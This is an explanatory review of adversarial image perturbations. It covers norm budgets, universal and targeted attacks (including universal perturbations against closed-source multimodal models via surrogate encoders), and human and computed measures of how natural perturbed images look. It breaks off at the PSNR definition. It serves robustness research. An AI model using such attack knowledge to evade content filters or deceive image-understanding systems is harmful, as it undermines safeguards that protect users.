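# Visual naturalness of adversarial perturbations under a fixed norm bound, and the repeated patterns of universal attacks

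## What a norm bound limits, and what "natural" and "template-like" mean

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels that makes a machine-learning model misread the image. A classifier that recognises a panda in a photograph may label it as something else after the change, although a person still sees a panda. Researchers use such perturbations to test how robust image models are, and attackers could use them against content filters, face recognition or commercial systems that answer questions about pictures. To compare attacks fairly, researchers usually set one numerical limit on the size of the change and count how often each attack succeeds within it. The limit doesn't determine what the change looks like. One photograph may look untouched while another, with a perturbation of the same size, has a visible texture. Some attacks that reuse a single perturbation leave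 the same texture on every image.

### Norms and budgets

A digital colour image is an array of numbers, with a brightness value for red, green and blue at every pixel. In the common 8-bit format, each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and most papers divide by 255 so the scale runs from 0 to 1. The perturbation, written δ, is an array of the same shape. The attacker adds it to the clean source image x, and the model receives x + δ.

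A norm condenses δ into one number. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, sets out the definitions in common use:

L∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An attack under an L∞ limit may change every value in the image by up to that limit. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed images, and it can stay small when many values each change slightly.

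Papers call the limit the norm bound, the budget or ε. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by up to 8 brightness steps. A budget of 16/255 allows up to 16, so a mid-grey value of 128 can end up anywhere between 112 and 144. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, puts 16/255 at about 6.3% of the full brightness range.

The L∞ limit began with an argument about image storage. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes below that precision. Researchers soon used budgets too large for this argument to justify. In a 2017 contest that Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the organisers drew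 the budget for each batch of 100 images at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16/255. A change of 16/255 survives storage, and the rounding argument gives no reason to expect that people will miss it. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, looked at 27 papers and found that a fifth assumed without evidence that such norms match human perception well, half used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

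Some recent work measures how much a perturbation at a given budget changes an image's appearance. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a perturbation at 8/255 with a mean LPIPS of 0.067 and a mean SSIM of 0.892. Both are computed measures of how alike two images look. LPIPS compares features inside a neural network and gives 0 for identical images, while SSIM compares local statistics and gives 1. On LPIPS, a near-lossless JPEG copy of the same pictures scored 0.006 and a two-pixel crop scored 0.074, so the attack was comparable to the crop. The perturbation was visible on close inspection in a minority of images. Other work also tests larger budgets. For *RAID*, a benchmark of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attack each of their 24,000 images at 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, the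 last of which is twice the largest budget in the 2017 contest.

### Image-specific, universal and targeted perturbations

An image-specific perturbation serves one image. The attacker looks for the δ within the budget that most increases the model's error on that image:

δ* = arg max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, y is the correct label and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from y. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a one-step approximation, the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, then moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, so almost every entry in the perturbation is +ε or −ε.

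A universal perturbation is a single δ for many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, who built theirs by passing through a set of images and accumulating small corrections, required that it change the model's answer on most images from a distribution μ:

P[f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)] ≥ 1 − η for x drawn from μ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The number η is the share of images on which the attacker tolerates failure. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, note that there is no natural cutoff above which a perturbation counts as universal. They describe only one technical difference from the image-specific case, which is that δ must not depend on the input.

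In a targeted attack only one wrong answer counts as success. The attacker picks a target t and makes the model's loss with respect to t as small as possible. For a universal perturbation this means an average over source images:

δ* = arg min E[L(f(x + δ), t)], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Dropping the average E gives the image-specific version. The target need not be a class label. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, use a target image. They seek one δ, within 16/255, that makes commercial image-and-text models describe arbitrary pictures as if they showed the target. The attacker cannot access the internals of those models, so they optimise δ on openly available image encoders as surrogate models, hoping the effect carries over.

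### Three perturbations with equal norms

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a standard input size for classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose three perturbations each change every value by exactly 16 steps, with no clipping to keep values between 0 and 255.

| Perturbation | L∞ norm | L2 norm (0–1 scale) | Mean change | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift of +16 | 16/255 | 24.3 | +16 steps | The whole picture is slightly lighter |
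| Random +16 or −16 for each value | 16/255 | 24.3 | About 0 | Fine coloured grain |
| Vertical stripes of +16 and −16, each 8 pixels wide | 16/255 | 24.3 | 0 | Regular light and dark bands |

The L2 figure is √150,528 × 16/255, or about 388 × 0.0627. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a study of neural networks as models of the brain, uses the same conversion to match an L∞ budget of 3/255 with an L2 budget of about 5 for images of this size.

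Switching to another p-norm would not distinguish the three. If each of a perturbation's n values is +a or −a, its p-norm is (n·aᵖ)^(1/p) = a·n^(1/p), which does not depend on the signs or positions of the changes.

Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, ran nearly this comparison on a real photograph. They added a constant to every pixel, then added the same constant with random signs. Both versions had a mean squared error of 400, or a change of 20 steps per pixel. SSIM was 0.982 for the uniform shift and 0.403 for the random one, and the two pictures looked drastically different. They traced such failures to assumptions that anyone using a p-norm accepts, usually without saying so: that neither the signs nor the spatial arrangement of the errors matters, that all pixels count equally, and that the same errors matter equally in any image.

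The last of these assumptions matters for universal attacks. Wang and Bovik added the same error pattern to two different photographs. Every norm of the error was identical, yet the distortion looked much stronger in one picture than in the other. Noise of even strength across a portrait also looked severe on the smooth skin of the face and negligible over patterned areas. Vision researchers call this effect masking, in which busy texture hides a change that would be visible on a plain surface. When an attacker adds a fixed δ to thousands of images, its visibility therefore varies from image to image even though its norm stays the same.

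An L∞ bound also doesn't limit how much of the picture changes. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives the extreme case, where changing only the top-left pixel by ε has the same L∞ norm as changing the entire image by ε. The L2 norm is larger when more pixels change by the same amount. For example, *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* confines its perturbations to a horizontal band covering 22% of the image height. On a 224 × 224 image with an L∞ bound of 16/255, the L2 norm of a perturbation in such a band is at most 11.4, less than half the maximum for a full-frame perturbation.

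A change can also look subtle but have a large norm. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe that moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer, but a large one in any p-norm for most images. Borji (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, and adds that a change with a small norm can remove an edge that the picture's meaning depends on.

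Perturbations of equal size can also differ in their effect on the model. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, whose output changes by the sum of each δᵢ times its weight. If each δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its weight, the output changes by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. If the signs are random, the average change is zero. The random array in the table would therefore have little effect on such a model, while an array of ±16 with the same norms but well-chosen signs could change its answer. The bound limits how far each value can move, but the attacker still chooses the signs and their arrangement, which also affect how the perturbation looks.

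### Imperceptible, natural and recognisable

Used loosely, "imperceptible" can mean several properties that need different tests. Gilmer and colleagues separated them in a taxonomy of what an attacker may have to achieve. An *indistinguishable* perturbation is one that nobody can detect by comparing the altered image with the starting image. A *non-suspicious* input is one that a person would take for a real one. A *content-preserving* perturbation can be as obvious as the attacker likes, as long as the subject of the picture stays the same.

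For a perturbed photograph, these become three questions. The first is whether people can tell it from its original; if they cannot, the perturbation is imperceptible. The second is whether it looks like an ordinary, unmodified image to someone who has never seen the original; if it does, it has visual naturalness. The third is whether a person can still recognise what it shows. The uniform shift of +16 might be perceptible, since a viewer with both versions side by side could notice that one is lighter, and still look natural, because photographs vary in exposure. Stripes of ±16 across a clear sky would probably be noticeable and look unnatural, but the aeroplane in that sky would still be perfectly recognisable. An image that nobody can tell from its original looks as natural as the original does, but a natural-looking image may still differ visibly from its original.

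Research on image quality distinguishes full-reference assessment, which compares an image with its original, from no-reference assessment, which judges the image alone. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, classed naturalness assessment as no-reference. Their participants saw one simulated driving scene at a time for 2.5 seconds, then rated its naturalness on a five-point scale. Unattacked scenes received a mean rating of only 3.93, so a perturbed image's score should be compared with the scores of similar clean images rather than with the top of the scale.

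*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for human evaluation of attacks that have no pixel-norm limit, builds that yardstick into a definition. People rate how modified an image appears, and the average rating of the perturbed image must be within a tolerance Δ, set at 0.2, of the average for images in the source collection. Preserved content is a separate condition, which requires that the label most people give stay the same. The paper calls the rating condition "imperceptibility", but it involves no side-by-side comparison and corresponds to what is here called naturalness. It also depends on the source collection. Many pictures in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, are old, low in resolution and unevenly lit, so a perturbed image with the same flaws matches its source even if it looks worse than a good modern photograph.

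Which property matters depends on who is looking. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would strictly need an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling case. A moderator who sees an uploaded picture normally has no original to compare it with, so naturalness is the more relevant standard there. For someone streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter, recognisable content is enough, since the viewers also want the stream to get through. Even whether a change is imperceptible depends on how long people look and how hard they try to find a difference. On the third question, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) stresses that adversarial examples are not by definition imperceptible, because otherwise none could change how a person reads a picture.

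### What repeats in a template-like pattern

The label "template-like", used in a 2026 remark about universal attacks, can refer to repetition across source images, across the area of a single image, or across targets and training runs. Evidence for one of these kinds of repetition is not evidence for the others.

Repetition across source images is true of every universal perturbation by definition, since the attacker adds the same δ each time. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats two perturbations as long lists of numbers and compares their directions:

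cos(δ₁, δ₂) = Σ δ₁ᵢ δ₂ᵢ / (‖δ₁‖₂ ‖δ₂‖₂)

The cosine similarity between two perturbations is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a pattern and its negative. A universal attack adds the same perturbation to every image, so the value is 1 by definition, apart from small differences due to clipping. The measurement is informative for a generator, a trained network that outputs a perturbation in a single pass. Kurakin and colleagues describe an early version that takes the clean image as its input. Such a network can produce a different δ for each image, so a cosine close to 1 would show that its perturbations barely depend on the image.

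The same formula can compare perturbations computed separately, in different training runs or for different targets. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five universal perturbations for one classifier, GoogLeNet, shuffling the training images differently each time. No pair had a cosine above 0.1, and they concluded that the perturbations were diverse, but they also remarked that all five "exhibit a similar pattern". Both observations can hold. For two independent random ±16 arrays of the size used above, the cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√150,528, or about 0.003, so a value of 0.1 would be far outside chance. The cosine varies more for coarser textures because they have fewer independent values.

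A more basic limitation is that cosine similarity compares values position by position. Shifting a copy of the table's stripes sideways by 4 pixels, half the width of a stripe, lowers its cosine with the original to 0. Shifting it by 8 pixels lowers the cosine to −1, because every light stripe then lies over a dark one. A viewer would still call these the same stripes. A low cosine between runs therefore rules out identical arrays but not a shared texture. An attack's design can also make perturbations for different targets more likely to resemble each other. Lu and colleagues start each target's perturbation from the same learned pattern, so some overlap would be unsurprising.

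For repetition across the area of one image, as in a tiled texture, the suitable measure is spatial autocorrelation. It compares a perturbation with a copy of itself displaced by u rows and v columns, where whatever leaves one edge re-enters at the opposite one:

A(u, v) = Σ δ(i, j) · δ(i + u, j + v) / Σ δ(i, j)²

The sums run over all pixels and the three colour channels, usually after subtracting the mean, which removes any uniform shift. For random ±16 values, the autocorrelation is near 0 at every displacement except zero. For the 8-pixel stripes, it is −1 at a sideways displacement of 8 pixels and 1 at 16, 32, 48 and so on. A smooth or blurred perturbation also correlates with itself over short distances, so separate peaks further out are the evidence for tiling. Sliding the whole pattern sideways doesn't change its autocorrelation, so comparing the autocorrelations of two perturbations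 can reveal a shared texture that their cosine misses.

Park and colleagues also used displacement, but to test whether a perturbation still works after it is moved. They shifted targeted perturbations over 256 test images, again with wrap-around, on a ten-class task. Image-specific perturbations did no better than chance (10%) once the shift exceeded eight pixels, whereas universal ones kept some of their effect at many positions. A model may respond to a single motif wherever it appears, so this result does not show that universal perturbations are tiled textures. The universal perturbations in this experiment contained local shapes resembling their targets, including birds and the heads of dogs and cats.

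## Experiments with human observers

Only tests with people can show whether viewers notice a perturbation or find a perturbed image unnatural. Results vary widely, even under the same norm bound. At 8/255, participants identified over 80% of the perturbed images in one experiment and 27.4% in another. The experiments differed in the attacks used, the mix of clean and perturbed images, and how often each photograph appeared, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing the experiment's design.

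### Spotting perturbed images

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, report the higher figure. The two researchers, from the University of Notre Dame, recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person first saw a clean image beside one perturbed at 8/255, then a second pair with a perturbation of only 1/255, to show how hard the task could be. Participants then judged whether each of 50 images was perturbed. These were ten bird photographs, each in five versions: clean, and perturbed at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. All the images measured 224 × 224 pixels, and the perturbations came from attacks on one of two classifiers, ResNet50 or DenseNet121.

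Participants identified more than 80% of the images perturbed at 8/255 and most of those at 4/255, but they almost always missed the weakest perturbations. The paper plots the detection rate for every budget and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean images that people called perturbed), but its text gives no exact figures for either. Redgrave and Czajka concluded that perturbations of 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as successful attacks, and that weaker ones are the greater risk where a human operator could step in.

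The false-alarm rate matters because four-fifths of the images were perturbed. Someone who answered "perturbed" every time would have caught all of them. Psychologists separate sharp eyes from a readiness to say yes with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The sensitivity index d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If H is 80% and F is 10%, d′ is about 2.1, so people discriminate well. If F is 50%, d′ falls to 0.84, and if F is also 80%, it is zero. Within this survey, however, larger perturbations were easier to see. A readiness to say yes can't explain the rise in detection from 1/255 to 8/255, because the same people judged all the budgets against the same clean images.

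Each bird also appeared five times. Nobody told participants which version was the original, but they could compare a picture with their memory of an earlier version. The task therefore falls somewhere between comparing an image with its original and judging it alone.

The lower figure comes from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacking models that take both images and text. Participants saw 25 clean images and 25 perturbed by an attack called M-Attack-V2, in random order, and labelled each one. They identified 42% of the perturbed images at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Their accuracy on clean images also fell at the smaller budget, so they were worse at telling the two kinds apart, not just more reluctant to say "perturbed".

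Half the images in this test were perturbed, compared with 80% in the Notre Dame survey, and people usually report a signal more often when signals are common. The two experiments also used different attacks and photographs. Neither isolates the effect of any of these factors, so neither result can be taken as a general measure of how visible an 8/255 perturbation is.

A second test in the 2026 paper compared four attacks under the same L∞ limit of 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack. The experimenters told them that half the images were perturbed, although all of them were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the AnyAttack images, 54% of the SSA-CWA images, and about 30% of the images from each of two versions of M-Attack. Because everyone had to pick 20 of the 40, the four rates must average 50%. They therefore rank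 the attacks but don't measure how visible each one is, and the images left unpicked may also have looked perturbed. With ten participants the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 84% and 30% is large.

### The smallest change people notice

Experimenters can also let participants set the strength of a perturbation themselves. Sen and colleagues did this to test whether any pixel p-norm matches human perception. If one does, then for some value of p every image x has a single threshold r(x), and:

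a viewer notices the change δ exactly when ‖δ‖ₚ ≥ r(x)

The threshold may differ between a panda and a parrot. It may not differ between two patterns on the same panda.

The experiment used three photographs from ImageNet, of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants used two arrow keys to strengthen or weaken a perturbation step by step, and submitted the picture once it looked just noticeably different from the original. They compared the two from memory, but could see the original again by reducing the perturbation to zero. Each photograph had ten perturbation patterns. Two came from real attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps. For the other eight, the researchers chose a set of pixel values and changed each by the same amount, raising those below 128 and lowering the rest.

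Sen and colleagues enrolled 68 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and used four guard trials to identify those who weren't paying attention. In each guard trial, the picture stayed the same until step 20, when a very noisy version replaced it. The analysis included only the 42 people who stopped within two steps of that point in all four trials.

Two patterns that alter the same number of values by the same a have the same p-norm, whatever p is, because the norm ignores where the changes are. Participants noticed some of these patterns at a lower a than others on the same photograph, so no choice of p can account for their thresholds. On the cat, the median participant noticed a change to 288 red values at 62 steps when the values were scattered and at 37 steps when they lay around the eyes. On the panda, the median threshold was 57.5 steps for 288 scattered red values and 31 steps for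 all three colour channels at 96 scattered pixels, which also makes 288 values.

The size of the changed area also had an unexpected effect. Changing more values by the same amount gives a larger p-norm for any finite p, so people should notice the change sooner. On the panda image, however, the median threshold was 6 steps for a central square of 101 × 101 pixels and 9.5 steps for the entire image. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the animal's black and white fur. If they are right, a weak change with a visible outline can be more noticeable than a stronger one spread evenly over the whole image.

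Their figures also give a rough visibility threshold for real attacks. For the fast gradient sign method on the panda, the median sum of absolute changes at the threshold was 1,068,581, or about 4 brightness steps for each of the image's 268,203 values. This is close to the budget at which most people in the Notre Dame survey began to detect perturbations. On the macaw, projected gradient descent became noticeable at an L2 norm of about 1,049 on the 0–255 scale, or roughly 2 steps per value (root mean square). The pattern that moved every value towards mid-grey, a smooth change that mostly lowers contrast, reached an L2 norm about four times as large (4,402, or 8.5 steps per value) before the median participant noticed it.

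Three photographs are enough to refute a rule meant to hold for every image, but too few to show how badly norms fail in general. Of the measures Sen and colleagues tried, including SSIM, the 3-norm varied least at the point where participants noticed a change, though it still varied considerably. The task also made changes easier to detect, because participants knew a change was coming and each key press swapped one version for the next in the same place, so they may have seen a flicker that a still image would not have. The researchers acknowledged that a real inspector may never see the original, so their thresholds show when a change becomes perceptible, not whether the changed image looks natural.

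People tend to agree about which changes are small. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, built human choices into an attack. A program proposes altered images, a person picks those closest to the original, and the program bases its next proposals on those picks. To check whether the result depended on who was picking, they showed 20 participants ten source images, each with up to 20 altered versions, and asked for the five closest to each original. On average, a participant's selection differed from the group's by 0.73 choices. A selection by the L1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes, differed by 1.18. Random picking from 20 versions would give 3.75, so the L1 norm captured part of what people saw. Like the human study used to validate LPIPS, this experiment measured similarity to an original, not realism.

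### Judging an image without its original

For SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues asked 346 people how real a series of images looked. None of the six attacks they tested has a pixel-norm bound. Three alter colours, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator, to redraw part or all of an image. The ratings therefore don't measure how natural a perturbation of 8/255 or 16/255 looks, but the method would work equally well for norm-bounded attacks.

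Participants first had to read five plates from a colour-blindness test and pick the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. They then rated 106 images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real): 50 unaltered ImageNet photographs, 50 altered by one attack, and six attention checks. Some checks were grossly distorted pictures, and others displayed an instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two or more checks was excluded. Because the software drew the two sets of 50 independently, a participant might never see both versions of a photograph. Of 599 people invited, 346 provided usable ratings.

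An ordinary significance test would not suit the question these ratings were meant to answer, because it tests for a difference, and a small experiment can miss one for lack of data. Suppose people choose the altered image from a pair 20 times and are right 11 times. That is not significantly better than guessing, but the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 32% to 77%, so they may be fairly good at the task. If they are right 1,020 times out of 2,000, the interval narrows to between 49% and 53%, which does support a claim that people can hardly tell the images apart.

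An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers set the largest difference they would still regard as negligible, here 0.2 rating points, and then need evidence that the true difference is smaller. With Δ as the mean rating of real images minus the mean rating of altered ones, the data must rule out both of these possibilities:

Δ < −0.2 (altered images look clearly more real)

Δ > 0.2 (altered images look clearly less real)

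Fazlija and colleagues also used a statistical model that accounts for repeated ratings by the same person, since 50 answers from one participant are not independent observations. All six attacks failed the test.

| Attack | Typical visible change | Success rate | Real images | Altered images | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Greyish tint | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Patches of distinct colour | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
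| Natural Color Fool | Strong colour across the image | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Altered background edges, overly smooth textures | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Sharpened edges, deformed background details | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Whole image redrawn, less detailed background | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

The evidence for a difference is much stronger than a failed equivalence test alone, which can also result from too little data. Even the smallest gap is more than five times the tolerance, and the p-value for ruling out Δ > 0.2 was 1.000 in every case. In a one-sided test, a p-value that close to 1 means the data strongly support a difference above 0.2.

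Fazlija and colleagues attacked a classifier trained to resist perturbations, and they suggest that this may have forced the attacks to make more obtrusive changes than a standard model would have. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019), which includes a study of how 35 people perceived two variants of one attack, likewise notes that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably on robust networks.

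Ratings of real images averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the experiments but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP and 0.72 alongside ACA, although the photographs came from the same collection. Fazlija and colleagues think that subtler alterations made people doubt the real images too. Participants in those two experiments also took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. The real-image averages differ by up to 0.44 points, more than twice the tolerance, so the clean images used for comparison need ratings from the same people in the same session.

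Since a study of this kind costs about £215 per attack, the team tested whether a model could do the initial screening. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts images, the same scale and one image at a time. It gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs and negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the images from four of the attacks. It gave negative ratings to 61% of the ACA images and only 29% of the AdvPP images, even though people rated the AdvPP images negatively on average. Rating all 2,966 altered images from a fully successful attack would cost about $4.90. A model like this can cheaply weed out obviously unnatural images, but it performed worst on the images that people found most convincing. Perturbations designed to mislead image-and-text models might also mislead the model doing the rating.

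*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler rating design for attacks disguised as damage to road signs. Thirty-two participants rated ten groups of images for realism from 1 to 5. Each group contained a real sign and three attacked ones, in random order and with the method hidden. Real signs averaged 4.17 and simulated damage 3.66, while signs with laser beams or shadows averaged 2.17 and 1.66. The statistical test showed that ratings differed among the four types. The paper describes simulated damage as closely matching real signs, but the test did not assess whether the two were equivalent. The gap of 0.51 between them would exceed a tolerance of 0.2 on this scale.

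### What affects ratings of naturalness

Claims that attacks look natural often have little evidence behind them. Li and colleagues surveyed 48 papers on attacks against physical objects, 20 of which described their attacks as natural or stealthy. Of those 20, eleven included no experiment to support the description, and five included tests with people. The team created the Physical Attack Naturalness dataset to try to measure naturalness under controlled conditions.

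The dataset consists of 2,688 images of vehicles from a driving simulator. Each vehicle carries one of five attacks, ordinary decorative paint or no added pattern, and the images vary in background, lighting, distance and camera angle. The researchers recruited 126 people on a university campus. Each person rated 320 images in eight sessions while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, and at least ten people rated every image. The attacks are designed for physical objects rather than as small perturbations of a finished photograph, so the scores again do not apply directly to images within an L∞ limit.

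The most natural attack averaged 2.77 on the five-point scale, well below the 3.93 for clean vehicles. Every viewing condition the researchers varied except the background had a significant effect. Vehicles looked more natural from further away and in brighter light, and changing the viewing conditions alone could raise a rating by up to 34.73%. The content of the pattern mattered less. Three of the attacks hide their pattern in an ordinary picture, such as a bird or a smile. Replacing that picture with a cat, the most natural-looking option, raised their ratings by 5% to 8%.

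Viewing conditions could also change which of two attacks looked more natural. The UPC attack looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 metres and from certain angles. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting naturalness under several conditions. The same advice makes sense for a universal perturbation, because its visibility changes with the source image and ratings from a few chosen photographs could favour either side of a comparison.

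Participants gave lower naturalness ratings when their gaze was more concentrated or rested more on the vehicle. The researchers suggest that attackers could improve naturalness by drawing attention away from the vehicle. The correlation does not establish this, since people may look at a vehicle more because they have already noticed something wrong with it. One attack in the dataset was designed to evade human attention, but it did not produce a distinctive gaze pattern.

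In interviews afterwards, some participants said they had trouble choosing between two adjacent ratings, and others said they had gradually developed a vague standard for each level. People base such standards on the images they see, which could help explain why SCOOTER's real photographs scored lower when shown alongside images with subtler alterations.

### How the design changes the answer

The experiments differ in whether people can consult the original, and hence in what their answers measure.

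| Experiment | Sight of the original | Size of the change | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Unlabelled, among the 50 images | L∞ budgets of 1 to 8/255 | Detection by people looking for perturbations |
| Sen and colleagues | Available throughout | Set by the participant | Threshold for noticing a change |
| Salamati and colleagues | Beside the altered versions | No fixed budget | Relative likeness to the original |
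| Fazlija and colleagues | Only by chance | No norm bound | Apparent realness beside clean images |
| Li and colleagues | No paired original | No norm bound | Naturalness of a scene viewed briefly |

If participants cannot tell a perturbed image from the original when shown both, this is strong evidence that the perturbation is imperceptible. If they notice a difference, the perturbed image may still look natural. A test without the original measures naturalness directly, but participants may miss changes they would notice in a direct comparison.

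Expectations also matter, because participants in the detection experiments knew that some of the images had been altered. Fazlija and colleagues worded their advertisement to avoid priming people, but the check before the main task explained common kinds of editing and showed six examples. Someone scrolling through ordinary photographs has had no such preparation and may miss more alterations. Suspicion can also build up during a test. *IAP* (2025), a paper on attacks confined to a small patch of an image, describes an experiment in which 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean and attacked images side by side. A few answered that both were adversarial, which the paper attributes to suspicion from repeated comparisons.

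The answers people can choose from also affect the results. In the patch experiment, people could choose the left image, the right image, "both look clean" or "both look adversarial". They correctly identified the attacked image in 94.5% of pairs for an older method and in 4.2% for the new one. The 4.2% is below the 25% expected from random choice among four answers because people mostly chose "both look clean". *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a similar test in which 26 volunteers could answer "both images are the same". For each budget, every volunteer judged 30 pairs, giving 780 answers, so error rates can be compared between budgets.

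Forcing people to choose between two images can reveal effects that they do not report. Google DeepMind (2024) describes an experiment in which participants saw two perturbed versions of the same picture. A model misclassified one as a cat and the other as a truck, though neither looked like a cat or a truck to a person. When asked which was more cat-like, participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily, yet they picked the "cat" version more often than chance. An above-chance result on such a question is therefore not evidence that people find an image unnatural.

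Viewing time ranged from 2.5 seconds per image in the driving study to unlimited in the road-sign study. Participants in the p-norm experiment spent an average of 33 minutes on 34 trials, or nearly a minute per trial. SCOOTER's averages work out to 10 to 13 seconds per image, including the preliminary checks. Longer inspection gives people more chance to find a faint texture, but none of these four experiments varied viewing time while keeping the images fixed, so how much it affected the results is unknown.

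The display determines which patterns the eye can resolve. Li and colleagues used a 16-inch screen with 2560 × 1600 pixels at a distance of about 70 centimetres, so one degree of the visual field covered about 91 pixels. At actual image size, a grain that alternates from one pixel to the next has about 45 cycles per degree, near the limit of human vision. Light and dark stripes 8 pixels wide have 5.7 cycles per degree, close to the range where the eye is most sensitive to contrast. Both patterns can have the same norm. If the viewer enlarges the image fourfold, the grain drops to about 11 cycles per degree and becomes much easier to see. A perturbation that goes unnoticed at actual size may therefore be noticed when the image is enlarged, especially if it is fine-grained.

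Online experiments have little control over viewing conditions. Fazlija and colleagues excluded people who were not using desktop computers, but screen resolution still varied. Printing can also affect how visible a perturbation is. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts examined printed examples of perturbed ballots and chose by majority vote which perturbations were imperceptible. They accepted an L∞ budget of 16/255, twice the level at which participants in the Notre Dame survey identified most perturbed photographs on screen. The contrast is only suggestive because the panel was small and judged a different kind of image, but it shows that a paper's claim of imperceptibility may depend on a particular medium and a handful of observers.

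### Universal and image-specific perturbations compared

None of these experiments tests whether people find a universal perturbation less natural than an image-specific one of the same size, which is the question most relevant to universal attacks. A search found no human experiment that compares the two at an explicitly equal norm bound.

The experiment closest to this topic is in *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), a paper on models that detect manipulated faces. Participants saw a clean face image beside a second version and rated the loss of quality on a scale where 5 meant the least degradation. The second version had an individual perturbation, a universal perturbation, random noise or no change. Each of these four conditions had 300 pairs, and 775 people gave a total of 39,680 ratings, or about 33 per pair.

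Identical pairs averaged 4.49, so people reported some degradation where there was none. Universal perturbations and random noise scored close to that baseline, and the paper concludes that the universal perturbations were visually negligible. It also recommends that future individual attacks constrain local smoothness, which suggests that the individual perturbations were more visible.

This result is evidence against a general assumption that universal perturbations look worse. It would be conclusive for these faces only if the universal and individual perturbations had the same norm, and the description of the rating test does not give a common norm bound. If the individual perturbations were larger, that alone could explain the result. Participants could also see the clean image, so their ratings measure visible degradation, not whether the face would look natural by itself. Face images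 resemble one another far more than photographs in general do, so these ratings cannot show how the same fixed perturbation would look across skies, foliage, printed text and streets.

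## Computed measures of visibility and naturalness

Human experiments take time and money, so many papers on new attacks measure visibility with a formula instead. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) names three common choices: PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. Each compares a perturbed image with its original and gives a single number. They differ in how much they account for the arrangement of the changes, which a norm does not measure.

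### PSNR and SSIM

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes over all n values in the image:

MSE = (1/n) Σ δᵢ²

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

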